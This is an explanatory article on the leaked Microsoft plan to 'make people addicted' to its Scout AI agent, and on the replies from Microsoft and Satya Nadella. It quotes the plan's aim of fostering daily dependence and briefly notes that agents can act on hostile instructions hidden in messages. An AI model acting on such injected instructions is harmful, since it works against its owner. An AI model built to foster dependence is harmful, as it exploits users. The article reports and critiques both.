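# How Microsoft and Satya Nadella answered the leaked plan to make people "addicted" to Scout

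## What is Microsoft Scout, and what did the leaked plan say?

Microsoft Scout is an AI agent for office work. Microsoft announced it on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual conference for software developers, as an "always-on personal agent" for people who use Microsoft 365, the company's suite of workplace programs. The same day, the news site 404 Media reported on an internal Microsoft plan for Scout. The plan's first phase was titled "Make people addicted". Other outlets picked up the phrase within a day, and by 5 June Microsoft and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had both responded to it.

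### What Scout does

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as write text. It can use other programs, so it can send an email as well as draft one. A chatbot waits for a question, but some agents begin work without a prompt. Scout runs on OpenClaw, which is open-source agent software. According to a United Nations University article, OpenClaw keeps a program running continuously to connect the user's messaging apps and other tools to an outside language model, and by default the agent reads through a checklist every 30 minutes. Scout has a similar function, called "heartbeat mode" in Microsoft's documentation, that runs prompts in the background on a schedule.

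In its launch post, Microsoft presented Scout as the first of a new category of agents, "Autopilots", which have their own identity in an organisation's staff directory and act on a worker's behalf without needing a prompt each time. Scout connects to Teams (chat and video meetings), Outlook (email and calendar), OneDrive (a worker's own files) and SharePoint (files and pages that colleagues share). Workers talk to it in Teams. It uses the messages, calendar entries and files in those programs to arrange meetings across time zones, prepare material for them, block out calendar time before deadlines and flag stalled decisions. A desktop app also gives it access to the web browser and to files on the worker's computer. Semafor gave more everyday examples, including ordering lunch from Chipotle and filing expenses, but was sceptical about the expenses.

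Scout stores a user's preferences, past decisions and working habits, and Microsoft says it is meant to become more useful as this memory grows. It requires approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. The user can pause or cancel it at any point, and the employer decides which resources it can access.

Few people outside Microsoft could try Scout in June. The company opened it to a small group of customers in private preview and to organisations in Frontier, its early-access programme for unfinished AI products. Each user also needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The Miami Herald's *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent*, a piece from the financial site TheStreet, dated the first access to the last quarter of 2026. That conflicts with Microsoft's own post, which is the better source.

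### From Lobster to ClawPilot to Scout

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and it went viral early the next year. People gave it access to their accounts and let it send emails, edit calendars and publish blog posts for them. This worried security specialists, because an agent that reads messages from strangers and has access to its owner's accounts may act on hostile instructions hidden in those messages. GeekWire reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Defender security team advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer, and that Nadella had likened it to a virus a few months earlier.

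Scout came out of two side projects by Microsoft employees. Omar Shahine, who now leads the product, built an assistant at home on OpenClaw and named it Lobster. It had its own email address and Apple account, handled his family's travel and sent reminders. Shahine demonstrated it to Microsoft's AI Accelerator group on 26 February 2026. By 31 March he had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365 in a form that nontechnical people could use, an effort called Project Lobster. Meanwhile Jakob Werner, a member of Microsoft's technical staff, was working on an OpenClaw-inspired desktop agent for colleagues, known internally as ClawPilot. According to Microsoft's developer site, thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks, and Werner soon joined Shahine's small team.

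Microsoft began its internal pilot of ClawPilot in March. GeekWire reported that by 1 May more than 3,000 people at Microsoft were using it daily, up from 100 a week earlier. In its launch post, Microsoft described the June release as an extension of the "early Microsoft Scout desktop experience" that its employees already had. So the app that outside customers could install on 2 June was essentially the one the leaked plan was about.

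### The text of the plan

The plan is not public. 404 Media saw the document and quoted from it, and the other outlets worked from 404 Media's report. That first report, *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*, requires a free sign-up beyond its opening paragraphs. Anyone can read the wording of phase one in 404 Media's follow-up later that week, *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*. The technology site Futurism printed the same sentences on 3 June in Landymore (2026), *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI*. The match suggests that the sentences were transcribed accurately, but it does not independently verify the document, because Landymore took the text from 404 Media.

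The document is titled "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster". A one-line summary under the subheading "ClawPilot Overall Plan" describes the strategy as "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform". A form of the word "addicted" therefore appears at least twice, once in the name of a phase and once in a description of the app, so it is hard to attribute to a single careless heading.

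Phase one, "Make people addicted", has three sentences. The first is an instruction to "Continue shipping the standalone ClawPilot experience", meaning the desktop app on its own, before any deeper connection to other products. The second lists the team's tasks, which were to "Pilot the UX" (the user experience, or how the app looks and feels to use), attract more users, and develop a range of skills and tools that would lead people to "depend on it daily". The third is a progress report: "This is already happening organically."

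A "skill" in OpenClaw is a stored set of instructions for a particular task, so a larger set of skills lets the agent take over more of somebody's job. The three sentences give no other way for people to become dependent on ClawPilot. They don't mention the features that social media apps use to hold attention, such as endless feeds or daily streaks. But their heading names addiction as the aim, and they present dependence as a goal for the team rather than a side effect of a good tool.

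It is less clear which "people" the heading refers to. When Shahine and Werner wrote the plan, the users were Microsoft's own staff, and "pilot" and "already happening" both fit an internal trial. 404 Media reads the three phases as the launch plan for Scout, which would extend the first phase to customers. The wording alone does not settle this, but Microsoft later offered the same desktop app to outside organisations, which favours 404 Media's reading. IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* also quotes the document's description of the intended users as people in finance, legal, operations, HR and similar roles who "have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal" (the window in which programmers type commands). That describes a much wider market than the engineers who try out internal tools.

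Much less is known about the other two phases. In *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI*, an Android Authority article, Simons (2026) summarised them as connecting the app to more AI services and adding new features. IBTimes UK gives the same two steps in the same order, but neither article quotes the plan's wording for these phases. The Miami Herald's article connects the phrase "agentic platform" with a software kit that would let other companies build skills for Scout, which is a plausible guess about where the plan was heading.

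Some second-hand accounts claim more than the quoted words support. According to Notebookcheck's *AI addiction is Microsoft's primary ClawPilot goal, leaked documents reveal* (2026), functionality played only a subordinate role in phase one, and the Miami Herald's article sums up the strategy as habit first and capabilities later. But phase one includes building skills and tools, which are capabilities. Notebookcheck also reports that the document lists security and compliance among the important things "to figure out moving forward". This deserves more notice than it got, because those are large questions to leave open while growing the user base of an app that reads its users' mail and files.

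### Who wrote it, and who was using the app

The document lists Shahine and Werner as its authors and includes a note that it was "co-created turn-by-turn with AI. Human verified every sentence." Outsiders can't tell from this whether a person or a language model came up with "Make people addicted". If the note is accurate, though, a person read the phrase and kept it, so the use of AI doesn't make the phrase an accident.

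According to the plan, more than 1,000 Microsoft employees, including Nadella, were using ClawPilot, and it had become one of the most requested internal tools in the company with "No formal announcement, no marketing, no org-wide push". Shahine also cited "Daily Usage with High Retention", meaning that many users kept coming back. The team made these claims while arguing for its own project, and no outlet that repeated them gave the underlying data. The figure of 1,000 is at least of the right order, since it falls between the 100 and 3,000 daily users that GeekWire reported for successive weeks around the end of April. The plan may therefore date from that time, about a month before the launch. That inference is shaky if the plan counted everyone who had tried the app and GeekWire counted only those who used it each day.

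A company's own workforce is also an odd sample for concluding that something is happening "organically". A software company's employees like new tools more than most people do, and they have professional reasons to try what their chief executive is trying, so high retention among them is weak evidence of how an accountant or a personnel manager elsewhere would take to the app.

### Two employees, and three meanings of "addicted"

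404 Media asked Microsoft employees about the language, withholding their names so that they could discuss confidential documents. Two employees differed over whether it was shocking. One found the references to addiction "very troubling", said that addiction to chatbots and agents was already growing, and thought that no product should make it part of a strategy. This employee described the heading as "saying the quiet part out loud". The other asked whether addictive software wasn't the end goal of every major technology company, and joked that Microsoft was luckily "pretty bad at making addicting products" compared with some of its rivals. Neither, as quoted, dismissed the phrase as a joke or a slip, but two people can't show what employees across Microsoft think.

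They were probably also talking about slightly different things. The quoted parts of the plan don't define "addicted", which could mean compulsive use, habitual use or practical dependence.

Addiction in the clinical sense is compulsive use, in which a person struggles to control their use of something and continues despite harm. The first employee seems to have had this sense in mind, which also gave the headline its force at a time of growing worry about people's attachment to chatbots. Simons cited a recent study which found that chatbots can fuel delusions in vulnerable people, but granted that Scout is a tool for tasks and not a general chatbot. The published lines of the plan don't describe loss of control or harm.

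Habitual use is frequent, routine use without loss of control, which is how most office workers use email. Product teams measure it as retention, so the plan's claim about daily usage describes habitual use, and so, more or less, does the second employee's remark about what all software companies want. Social media, gaming and streaming companies routinely design for habitual use, as the Miami Herald points out, but they rarely describe the aim in clinical terms.

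Practical dependence means that a person cannot do their work as well, or at all, without the tool. A writer at Kotaku thought the plan obviously meant this, since nobody imagined workers craving another email written by Scout. The words "depend on it daily" support that reading, although "daily" also suggests habit. Habit and dependence often go together, but somebody who opens a news app every morning out of habit might lose nothing if it vanished. A bookkeeper who runs the payroll program only once a month may still be unable to pay anyone without it.

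## What did Microsoft's official statement say, and who received it?

Before publishing, 404 Media told Microsoft that its article was about the phrase "Make people addicted" and asked for comment, context and more information. Microsoft sent back a link to its launch post for Scout, which contains nothing about addiction or the plan. The company's first public answer came two days later, through other outlets.

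### From 2 to 6 June

404 Media published its report, by Jason Koebler and Emanuel Maiberg, on the afternoon of Tuesday 2 June. Android Authority followed at 3:45 AM Eastern time on 3 June with Simons's article, which relied on 404 Media's account of the leak. Landymore's piece for Futurism came out at 1:04 that afternoon.

On Thursday 4 June, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported Nadella's message to staff and carried a statement from a Microsoft spokesperson. Kotaku names the spokesperson as Frank Shaw, whom Battelle Media's *Should AI Be Addictive?* (2026) identifies as the head of corporate communications. At 1:36 AM on Friday 5 June, Android Authority added a longer version to the top of Simons's article and described it as a statement to Android Authority. On 6 June, Windows Central's *Satya Nadella denies claims Microsoft wants to “make people addicted" to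 AI* (2026) repeated a short version and credited it to The Information.

404 Media complained in its follow-up that "Microsoft said nothing to us". Kotaku wrote that the site had received no response at all, which overlooks the link. 404 Media also accused Microsoft of attacking its report to another outlet, but the published statement doesn't criticize the reporting. The harsh words were in Nadella's internal message. Kotaku asked Microsoft about the apparent contradictions, but its article includes no reply.

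Who got what may have been an innocent matter of timing, since the press office may not have had an agreed answer on launch day and Android Authority may have asked at a better moment. But that doesn't explain why Microsoft didn't send the statement to 404 Media once it existed. The choice of recipient also mattered because Koebler and Maiberg had seen the plan and could have asked follow-up questions about unpublished passages, while Simons had only their article to go on.

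### One statement in several lengths

In the five-sentence Android Authority version, Microsoft describes Scout as "an autonomous, personal agent for work" focused on helping people do tasks more effectively, "not encouraging dependency". It denies that more screen time is the goal and offers "more time back" instead. It calls its approach human-centred AI, "guided by our Responsible AI principles". Microsoft also calls the rollout thoughtful and says it will learn from customers as the technology changes and make sure that people have "clear choice and control in how they engage".

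Other outlets printed less of it:

| Part of the statement | Simons | Kotaku | 404 Media and Windows Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout as an "autonomous, personal agent for work" | Yes | No | No |
| Effective work, "not encouraging dependency" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "More time back", not more screen time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-centred AI and the Responsible AI principles | Yes | No | No |
| Thoughtful rollout, choice and control | Yes | Yes | No |

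Kotaku prints its version as one continuous quotation, with no ellipsis where the sentence about principles would be. Either Shaw gave The Information a shorter text or someone later cut the sentence. The sentence about choice probably did reach The Information, because The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan* also credits Shaw with a remark about choice and control. The Decoder reports Shaw as saying that Scout should ultimately lead to less screen time, but in the quoted statement Shaw only denies that more screen time is the goal.

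The short version of the statement in 404 Media and Windows Central contains only statements about Microsoft's aims. Those outlets left out all the parts that an outsider could check.

### Aims, and claims that outsiders can check

"Focus" and "goal" describe intentions. Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm that the company's focus is effective work rather than dependency, or that it wants to give people time back. A leaked plan is one of the few kinds of evidence about such intentions, and at least the heading of this one suggested the opposite.

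Microsoft could have supported its stated aims with measurements. If Scout saves people time, a trial could show how many hours a week. In its responsible AI FAQ for Scout, Microsoft lists four areas of evaluation: whether the agent completes the task, whether the output fits the user's request, how users rate the responses, and whether the product stays within the company's safety and compliance rules. Task completion has some bearing on "more effectively". The list includes neither time saved nor any measure of dependence, and the statement came with no figures. (Whether saved time would rule out dependence is a separate matter.)

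The claim about a careful rollout is easier to check, and it holds up reasonably well. In its launch post, Microsoft had already called the limited June release experimental. In a notice to administrators, which the IT company itelio copied in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft said that Scout was off by default and that it would give the date of a wider release later. Software companies usually release unfinished products gradually, so the rollout is little evidence of how Microsoft wanted people to relate to the finished one.

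That leaves the Responsible AI principles and the promise of choice and control. Both refer to things Microsoft has published in some detail.

### Who has the "choice and control"?

Microsoft promised "people" choice and control, without specifying whether it meant workers or their employers. Under the access rules at launch, employers decided whether Scout ran at all.

According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, before anyone in an organisation can sign in, an administrator must enrol the organisation in Frontier and switch on its features for everybody or for named users. The administrator must then set a policy in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, that permits Scout on particular devices. Microsoft suggests all devices for a broad rollout or a chosen group for a pilot. The Windows setting was still labelled "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access".

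The administrator must also complete an attestation, a form that records the organisation's agreement to use Scout. Microsoft requires it because Scout can send data outside Microsoft 365 for processing by AI models, for example through GitHub. Some protections that companies rely on don't apply to that processing, including commitments about where data is stored and how long it is kept. Finally, the administrator must assign GitHub Copilot Business or Enterprise licences.

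Anyone can download and install the app, but sign-in fails until the administrator has finished the required steps, and the app doesn't clearly indicate why. In its notice to administrators, Microsoft answers "Yes" to the question of whether users can enable and disable Scout themselves, but then explains that they can't successfully use it without the administrator's steps, so in effect they can't enable it themselves.

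Once Scout is running, workers have a good deal of control over what it does, and they can stop it if they dislike what it is doing. According to Microsoft's guide for new users, automatic approval is off by default, and workers can choose the folder Scout works in, pick the AI model, and view and manage what Scout has stored about their preferences. For heartbeat mode, the scheduled background work, they can write the prompt, choose an interval between 15 minutes and two hours, set the days and hours when it runs, and give it a separate set of permissions.

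They have limits, though. Each approval prompt has an "Always allow" option that lets similar actions run without a prompt in future, so a worker who tires of prompts can hand over more and more of the decisions. According to Microsoft's guide for new users, every action requires confirmation by default, but its general FAQ lists simple commands, such as those that display files, as running without a prompt. Employers can also set tighter limits than the worker chooses, because administrators can restrict or disable the modes that work without step-by-step approval and can withdraw access from particular people.

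A worker can technically decline to use Scout, since somebody has to install the app and sign in. But the access rules don't protect an employee whose manager expects the whole team to use it. That is a matter between employer and employee, as it is with email, and it would be unreasonable to expect a software company to settle it. Still, the phrase "clear choice" overstates the choice that the rules give individual workers.

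The controls also address risks other than the one the leak raised. Frontier enrolment keeps unfinished software away from customers who haven't asked for it. The Intune policy governs company devices, the attestation covers data leaving Microsoft 365, and the GitHub licence is for billing. The worker's own settings limit what Scout may do on their behalf. None of the settings Microsoft lists would show people how much they rely on Scout or help them rely on it less, so staff could become unable to manage their inboxes without it even if their company followed every access rule.

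### Do the Responsible AI principles cover dependence?

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six principles for the design and use of AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. None of them mentions dependence, addiction or habit. Accountability comes closest, because Microsoft explains it partly by asking how to create oversight so that humans can be "accountable and in control". That oversight wouldn't necessarily prevent dependence, because a person can control each action an agent takes and still be unable to do the job without the agent.

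Principles this broad don't list every harm, so the more detailed rules beneath them are a fairer test. Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal requirements that turn the principles into tasks for product teams. Two of its goals, on human oversight and on making systems understandable, require teams to help people stay aware of "over-relying on outputs". The Standard calls this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

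Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a guide for the people who design its interfaces, includes the same idea as a principle, "Prevent overreliance on AI", and scores products on it from 0 to 3. A product that scores 0 or 1 fails, however well it does elsewhere, and the team must change it before release. The remedies are disclaimers, links to sources, and small obstacles that make people think before acting on an answer.

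Microsoft has rules about reliance, but they concern misplaced trust in an answer, which is a different problem from practical dependence. For example, an office manager who reads every email Scout drafts, corrects the mistakes and approves each one by hand would show no automation bias. But if the manager has forgotten how the department's scheduling works because Scout has handled it for a year, the manager depends on Scout considerably, and the overreliance rules wouldn't cover that.

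Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, comes closer to the subject. It lists "emotional dependency" and misplaced trust as risks of conversational AI, and describes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for systems that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. The policy requires measures against human-like behaviour and sets boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with extra safeguards for young people. Parts of it might apply to Scout, which has memory and adapts to its user. But the policy addresses attachment to a chatbot as if to a person, which is quite different from needing an agent to get through the working day. The report also came out three months after the statement, so it is weak evidence of what Shaw had in mind in June.

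The statement's reference to Microsoft's six principles accurately describes company policy, but it does little to support the denial that precedes it, because the principles do not include "not encouraging dependency." Microsoft made that commitment in the statement itself.

### What Microsoft left out

None of the published versions mentions the leaked plan or its authors, Shahine and Werner. None uses the word "addicted" either; the closest term is "dependency". Microsoft neither confirmed nor disputed that the document was genuine. It also did not indicate whether the plan was a draft, whether anyone senior had approved it, or whether the Scout team was still working to it.

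Microsoft's statement could have gone out with the launch, apart from its slightly odd assurance that Scout doesn't encourage dependency. A reader who had missed the leak would not have learned from it that there was a leaked document. Microsoft may only have been avoiding repeating the accusation, as press offices often do, because repetition spreads it. Nadella did refer to the document in his message to staff.

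## What did Nadella write, and does his account of the document hold up?

Nadella's message consists of six short sentences and a link. The fullest text is in 404 Media's follow-up, which took it from The Information.

Nadella's message opens with "this is absolutely a non goal!" "This" must refer to the article behind the link, because the quoted text mentions neither "addicted" nor Scout. In software planning, a "non-goal" is something a team deliberately leaves out of a project's aims. Taken strictly, the phrase is a weak denial, since a company can leave addiction out of its goals and still build an addictive product. The Decoder printed the phrase as "not a goal", which loses the jargon.

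Nadella went further in the next sentence: "If anything we are doing the exact opposite." He described this as AI that "empowers and adds real value to human endeavor and broad economic growth!" Those are aims for AI in general, and he didn't connect them to anything Scout does. He gave his only instruction after that, in a sentence about making sure "that our teams are clear about this". Battelle Media quotes that sentence in slightly different words with the same meaning.

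He then wrote of the leak, "Not sure what this document is or who is writing and leaking this nonsense!" and added, "They may want to go work elsewhere".

Nadella doesn't seem to avoid the word "addictive" himself. On 13 June, Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"*, reported that Nadella had told staff to stop wasting tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill use of their models. Nadella also admitted to being a "tokenmaxxer", someone who uses AI as much as possible, and called it "addictive". He seems to have meant habitual use, or at worst an expensive habit. So on 4 June he was probably objecting to addiction as an aim, and he might not have minded a colleague casually calling ClawPilot addictive.

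The link went to Landymore's summary for Futurism, not to 404 Media's report. Landymore printed all of phase one and mentioned that the document listed Nadella among the app's users. But he didn't name Omar Shahine or Jakob Werner, and he opened with a joke about "some copywriter at Microsoft" being told off. Someone who read only that summary could easily think a junior employee had written the plan.

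### How an internal message became a "public" rebuke

404 Media dates the message to Thursday 4 June. Nadella could not have written it before the afternoon of 3 June, when Futurism published the article it links to.

Accounts differ on whom Nadella wrote to. The Decoder, citing The Information, says he wrote to "about 50 top engineers", while 404 Media says "staff". MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* (2026) mentions a message board, but the sentence could equally mean that Nadella posted there or that someone saw the leaked plan there. MediaPost also says The Information reported the plan before 404 Media, when 404 Media reported it first, so MediaPost is the weakest of the three sources.

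The accounts are compatible, though. An earlier Decoder article, also based on The Information's reporting, described an internal Teams channel of about 100 top engineers in which Nadella posts detailed criticism of Microsoft's AI products. A post in that channel, or in a smaller one like it, could be described as a message to staff, a message to senior engineers or, loosely, a message-board post. This is a guess, because no outlet has named the channel and the numbers don't match. The figure of 50 is the most specific and comes secondhand from the only outlet known to have obtained the message.

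The instruction about teams makes sense for an audience of that size, because Nadella was writing to people who could pass it on to the engineers under them. It is unknown whether they did, and none of these outlets reported a message from him to the whole workforce.

Several outlets nevertheless described Nadella's response as public. The Decoder's headline describes him "publicly" attacking a vice president's plan, MediaPost wrote that he criticized it "publicly", and Battelle Media wrote that he made "a very public point" of chastising his team and released a memo. None of them cites a public statement by Nadella, and all rely on the internal message. Microsoft didn't publish that message; according to 404 Media, The Information obtained it.

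Kotaku thought it "perhaps very convenient" that the message got out. The leak was convenient, because it gave Microsoft a forceful denial from its chief executive without exposing him to questions, but Kotaku offers no evidence that Microsoft arranged it. A company spokesperson gave a statement for the same article, so the press office knew the article was coming, but reporters routinely ask for comment before they publish. A note from the chief executive to dozens of people could also easily leak in a week when an internal plan already had. Nadella complained about leaking in the note itself, so he must have known that it might reach reporters. That makes it somewhat weaker evidence of his private opinion than an internal message would normally be.

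### 404 Media's rejoinder

404 Media replied with an article whose headline described Nadella as "Looking for Guy Who Did This". The joke refers to a television sketch in which a man in a hot-dog costume joins the search for whoever crashed a hot-dog-shaped car.

The article's main point was that there was no mystery about who wrote the plan. Shahine and Werner were named at the top of the document, and 404 Media had reported both names on 2 June. Shahine was also the person most closely identified with Scout. He wrote about it repeatedly on LinkedIn and his own blog, and he signed the launch post on Microsoft's site. *Omar Shahine posts*, his author page on Microsoft's blog, describes him as the corporate vice president who leads Scout. He has spent more than 25 years in product leadership at the company and previously ran the Microsoft Word team.

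404 Media calls both men executives, which probably overstates the rank of Werner, a member of technical staff. Still, the two men who wrote the plan were the leader of the whole project and the man who started the app.

404 Media concluded from this that Nadella either "does not know how to read" or doesn't know what is happening with some of his company's most prominent products. Both accuse him of ignorance. Kotaku made the accusation stronger, writing that 404 Media had pointed out that Nadella "knows exactly what the document is". The 404 Media article doesn't claim that, though its headline may have hinted at it.

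404 Media's reply is convincing about the document but less so about Nadella. The authors' names were "readily available" to him, as it wrote, but they were in the original report, not on the page he linked to. Still, Landymore's article made clear that the plan was for Scout, and Nadella could have asked the person in charge of Scout about it.

### What Windows Central made of it

Windows Central put the two accounts side by side on 6 June. Its article starts with Build and Microsoft's plans to turn Windows into an operating system for AI agents, then turns to the leak. It credits The Information for Nadella's message and the company statement, and 404 Media is its source for the text of phase one and the paragraph about the authors. It contains no new reporting on the plan or new comment from Microsoft.

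Windows Central probably copied the Microsoft spokesperson's statement from 404 Media and moved a quotation mark. It puts the words "Scout is for" inside the quotation, as if the spokesperson had said them. In 404 Media's follow-up, those words are the site's own lead-in, and they don't appear in the longer version that Microsoft gave to Android Authority.

After setting out both accounts, the article concludes that it is "impossible to tell what's true or false from the story" and asks readers whether they really think Microsoft wants to addict its customers. This is too pessimistic, because the two accounts barely contradict each other. 404 Media reported that a document existed, what it said and who had written it. Nadella wrote that he wasn't sure what the document was and that its aim was not Microsoft's. All of this could be true, but it is still unclear what Nadella knew when he wrote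 the message and how much authority the plan had inside Microsoft.

### Had Nadella seen the plan?

The simplest explanation of "not sure what this document is" is that Nadella had never seen it. Chief executives of very large companies don't read every product team's plans, and this team was small and informal. According to Microsoft's developer site, its members prefer to work asynchronously, and there is "a general consensus against meetings". Such a team probably writes many documents for its own use, and the plan may have been one that never went to a formal review where Nadella would have seen it.

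Critics replied that Nadella was too close to Scout for his account to be believable. He was certainly close to it. He gave the keynote at Build on the day of the launch and proclaimed a "new paradigm" of AI agents (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again*). Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* adds that he was the only presenter apart from product demonstrations, and takes this as a sign that his role had become much more hands-on over the previous year.

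Other reports support that impression. The Decoder's earlier article describes weekly hour-long meetings in which Nadella questions engineers about their work and gives specific instructions. It also mentions bug reports he sent directly to product groups. Fortune (2026) quotes Jacob Andreou, the executive vice president for Copilot, on a sprint (a short, intense burst of development) that Nadella joined. Andreou said it "set the tone for how hard the team was going to push".

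The plan itself names Nadella as a user of ClawPilot. *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'* (Barry, 2026) also lists him among the internal testers, but probably based on the same document. Whoever wrote the plan had an obvious reason to mention the most important person who had tried their app, and in the parts that outlets have quoted, they didn't say how often he used it.

All this shows that Nadella knew the product, but not that he knew the plan. Someone could test an app every day and complain about its bugs without learning what heading its developers had put over the next phase of their work. Nadella didn't claim that he had no idea what the document was *about*, though his involvement does make that harder to believe.

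Three months earlier, Nadella had told a Morgan Stanley audience that OpenClaw was innovative but that he couldn't launch it, because it would be "considered Microsoft launching a virus". Barry quotes the remark and treats Scout as a reversal of it. Morgan Stanley's summary of the talk, *Microsoft's Nadella* (2026), dates it to 4 March.

"Reversal" is a little strong, because Nadella was talking about OpenClaw itself, and Microsoft put its own identity system, access limits and approval steps around OpenClaw before releasing Scout. Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica, told Barry that the change showed competitive pressure "will almost always win in the end". Competitive pressure may well explain the timing, since the security worries largely remained in June.

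Nadella was already worrying in March about how an OpenClaw product would look with Microsoft's name on it. Shahine had demonstrated Lobster inside the company only six days before the talk, and the ClawPilot pilot began the same month. A chief executive with that worry would probably have objected to "Make people addicted" if he had noticed it in a plan. This is modest evidence that Nadella didn't notice the phrase, but he could still have skimmed the document and missed the heading.

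### Disowning the plan, or doubting its status

People also say "I'm not sure what this is" about things they recognise but want nothing to do with. 404 Media read the message this way when it described Nadella as "attempting to distance himself" from his own executives and their documents. He had good reason to distance himself. Sopuch pointed out to Barry that if Scout caused serious harm, a written strategy labelled "make people addicted" would become an exhibit in any regulatory inquiry. A chief executive who expected that would want a record of having rejected the plan early, but not of having read it.

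The timing partly supports this reading. 404 Media asked Microsoft about the phrase before publishing on 2 June, so the company had known of the problem for at least a day when Nadella wrote. He could have learned what the document was and who wrote it with one call to Shahine, so if he still didn't know, he hadn't tried very hard to find out.

But the last line of the message is hard to explain if he knew who wrote the document. He would have been suggesting, in front of about 50 senior colleagues, that the head of a product launched two days earlier might like to leave the company, and many of them could have worked out whom he meant. Chief executives sometimes write rash things, but the line makes more sense if he pictured an anonymous author, an impression Landymore's article encouraged.

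Nadella may also have meant that he didn't know what kind of document it was. The press didn't agree either. 404 Media called it a strategy document and a launch plan, The Decoder and Battelle Media called it a memo, and MediaPost called it a letter. It could have been an approved plan, a draft, or notes that the two men had written with an AI tool and shown to a few colleagues. Nobody has reported who received it or whether anyone above Shahine approved it. If it was only a working paper, Nadella could truthfully say that addiction was not a Microsoft goal, even though one team had written it down as one.

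That distinction would be fair for a document by a junior employee. It is much less persuasive here, because a product leader's plan can guide his own team without the chief executive's signature. The document also had "Plan" in its title. And "nonsense" is an odd word to use for a document if you are only unsure of its status.

Nadella had probably not read the plan and reacted to Landymore's summary of it without checking. If so, he was honest about his own knowledge but gave a misleading impression of the document. His readers would have pictured some unknown person writing nonsense, when the head of Scout had put his name to it. He may instead have seen the plan and pretended otherwise. Kotaku assumed this when it wrote that he "feigned disbelief", but its evidence, that he used the app and that the plan's authors were senior, doesn't show that he had read the document.

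### Who should "go work elsewhere"?

"They" in Nadella's last sentence refers to the people "writing and leaking this nonsense", as if one group had done both. That is very unlikely. Shahine and Werner had nothing to gain from embarrassing their own product on its launch day, and whoever gave a reporter a plan to "make people addicted" probably objected to it. 404 Media has not identified its source.

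So the remark covers both the people who wrote the plan and those who leaked it, though the two groups may have held opposite views of it. It tells the writers that Microsoft is no place for people who plan to get users addicted, and it warns employees who had exposed a plan that Nadella himself went on to reject. The Decoder's headline refers to a vice president's plan, which points towards the writers, but the quoted message doesn't mention a vice president, and The Decoder took that link from 404 Media's reporting. Kotaku wrote of "veiled threats" and didn't say against whom.

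The wording fits both targets, and there is no good reason to exclude either. "May want to" is milder than a threat of dismissal, though employees may not find it much more reassuring from a chief executive. An engineer who read the message could conclude that nobody should write such plans, or that nobody should let them get out. The second lesson would be more worrying for an employee like the one who told 404 Media that the language was "very troubling". Nadella, as quoted, didn't invite staff to report such plans inside the company, and he didn't ask how the phrase had got past the person who, according to the document, "verified every sentence".

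Nadella's complaint does suggest that the document was genuine. In complaining that somebody was "writing and leaking" it, he assumed that somebody inside the company wrote it. He called the contents nonsense but didn't call the document a fake, and the company statement didn't dispute its authenticity either. This doesn't confirm that it was genuine, particularly if Nadella knew the plan only from a summary. But if the document had been forged, Microsoft could easily have discredited it by saying so, and it had two days to ask the supposed authors.

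Circumstantial evidence also suggests that the document is authentic. 404 Media cited a second internal document about ClawPilot in its first report, and Shahine had posted screenshots of the app on his blog and on LinkedIn. Although Windows Central was still writing of Microsoft's "alleged plans" on 6 June, there was by then little reason to doubt that the document existed or that Shahine and Werner had written it. It was less clear what they had meant by "addicted".

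## How far did the replies address the plan's wording?

Neither Nadella nor Microsoft's press office quoted the plan in their replies, so readers had to work out which phrase each answer addressed. The table below pairs five phrases from the plan, as 404 Media printed them, with the closest line in either reply. An answer counts as a reinterpretation if it replaces the phrase with something else and addresses that instead.

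| Phrase in the plan | Closest line in either reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Make people addicted" | Nadella: "this is absolutely a non goal!" | Denied, as an aim |
| Skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily" | Company statement: "not encouraging dependency" | Denied, as an aim |
| "This is already happening organically" | Nadella: "we are doing the exact opposite" | Unanswered |
| "from addictive app to agentic platform" | Company statement: "an autonomous, personal agent for work" | Unanswered |
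| "Daily Usage with High Retention and intensity of usage" | Company statement: "Our goal isn't more screen time" | Reinterpreted |

Nadella's "non goal" is the plainest of these answers. He rejected the heading without qualification but did not explain what was meant by it.

The company statement comes closest to the plan's wording in the second row, where it uses "dependency" in response to "depend". That was the right phrase to address because it is the most concrete aim in phase one. It appears in the team's list of tasks, not in a heading that could be a joke.

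The two words aren't quite equivalent, however. People depend on buses and electricity without anyone objecting, whereas "dependency" usually refers to a problem. Microsoft could disown dependency and still hope that customers will rely on Scout every day, as many already do on Outlook. Read that narrowly, the denial doesn't change the team's task. But Microsoft was answering a leak about addiction, and most readers would have taken the denial to reject the whole idea, so it is fair to hold the company to the broader meaning.

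Nobody answered the third phrase, "already happening organically." It is a claim about what users were doing, so a denial about goals can't refute it. Microsoft could truthfully say that it wasn't encouraging dependency even if its own staff were becoming dependent without encouragement. Nadella's "exact opposite" comes nearest to an answer because it describes what Microsoft is doing as well as what it wants, but he didn't apply it to his colleagues' use of ClawPilot.

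It is also unclear whether "this" refers to the whole of phase one or only to the growing user base, for which GeekWire's figures are decent evidence. Microsoft could have found out more by asking employees in the pilot how well they would manage without the app.

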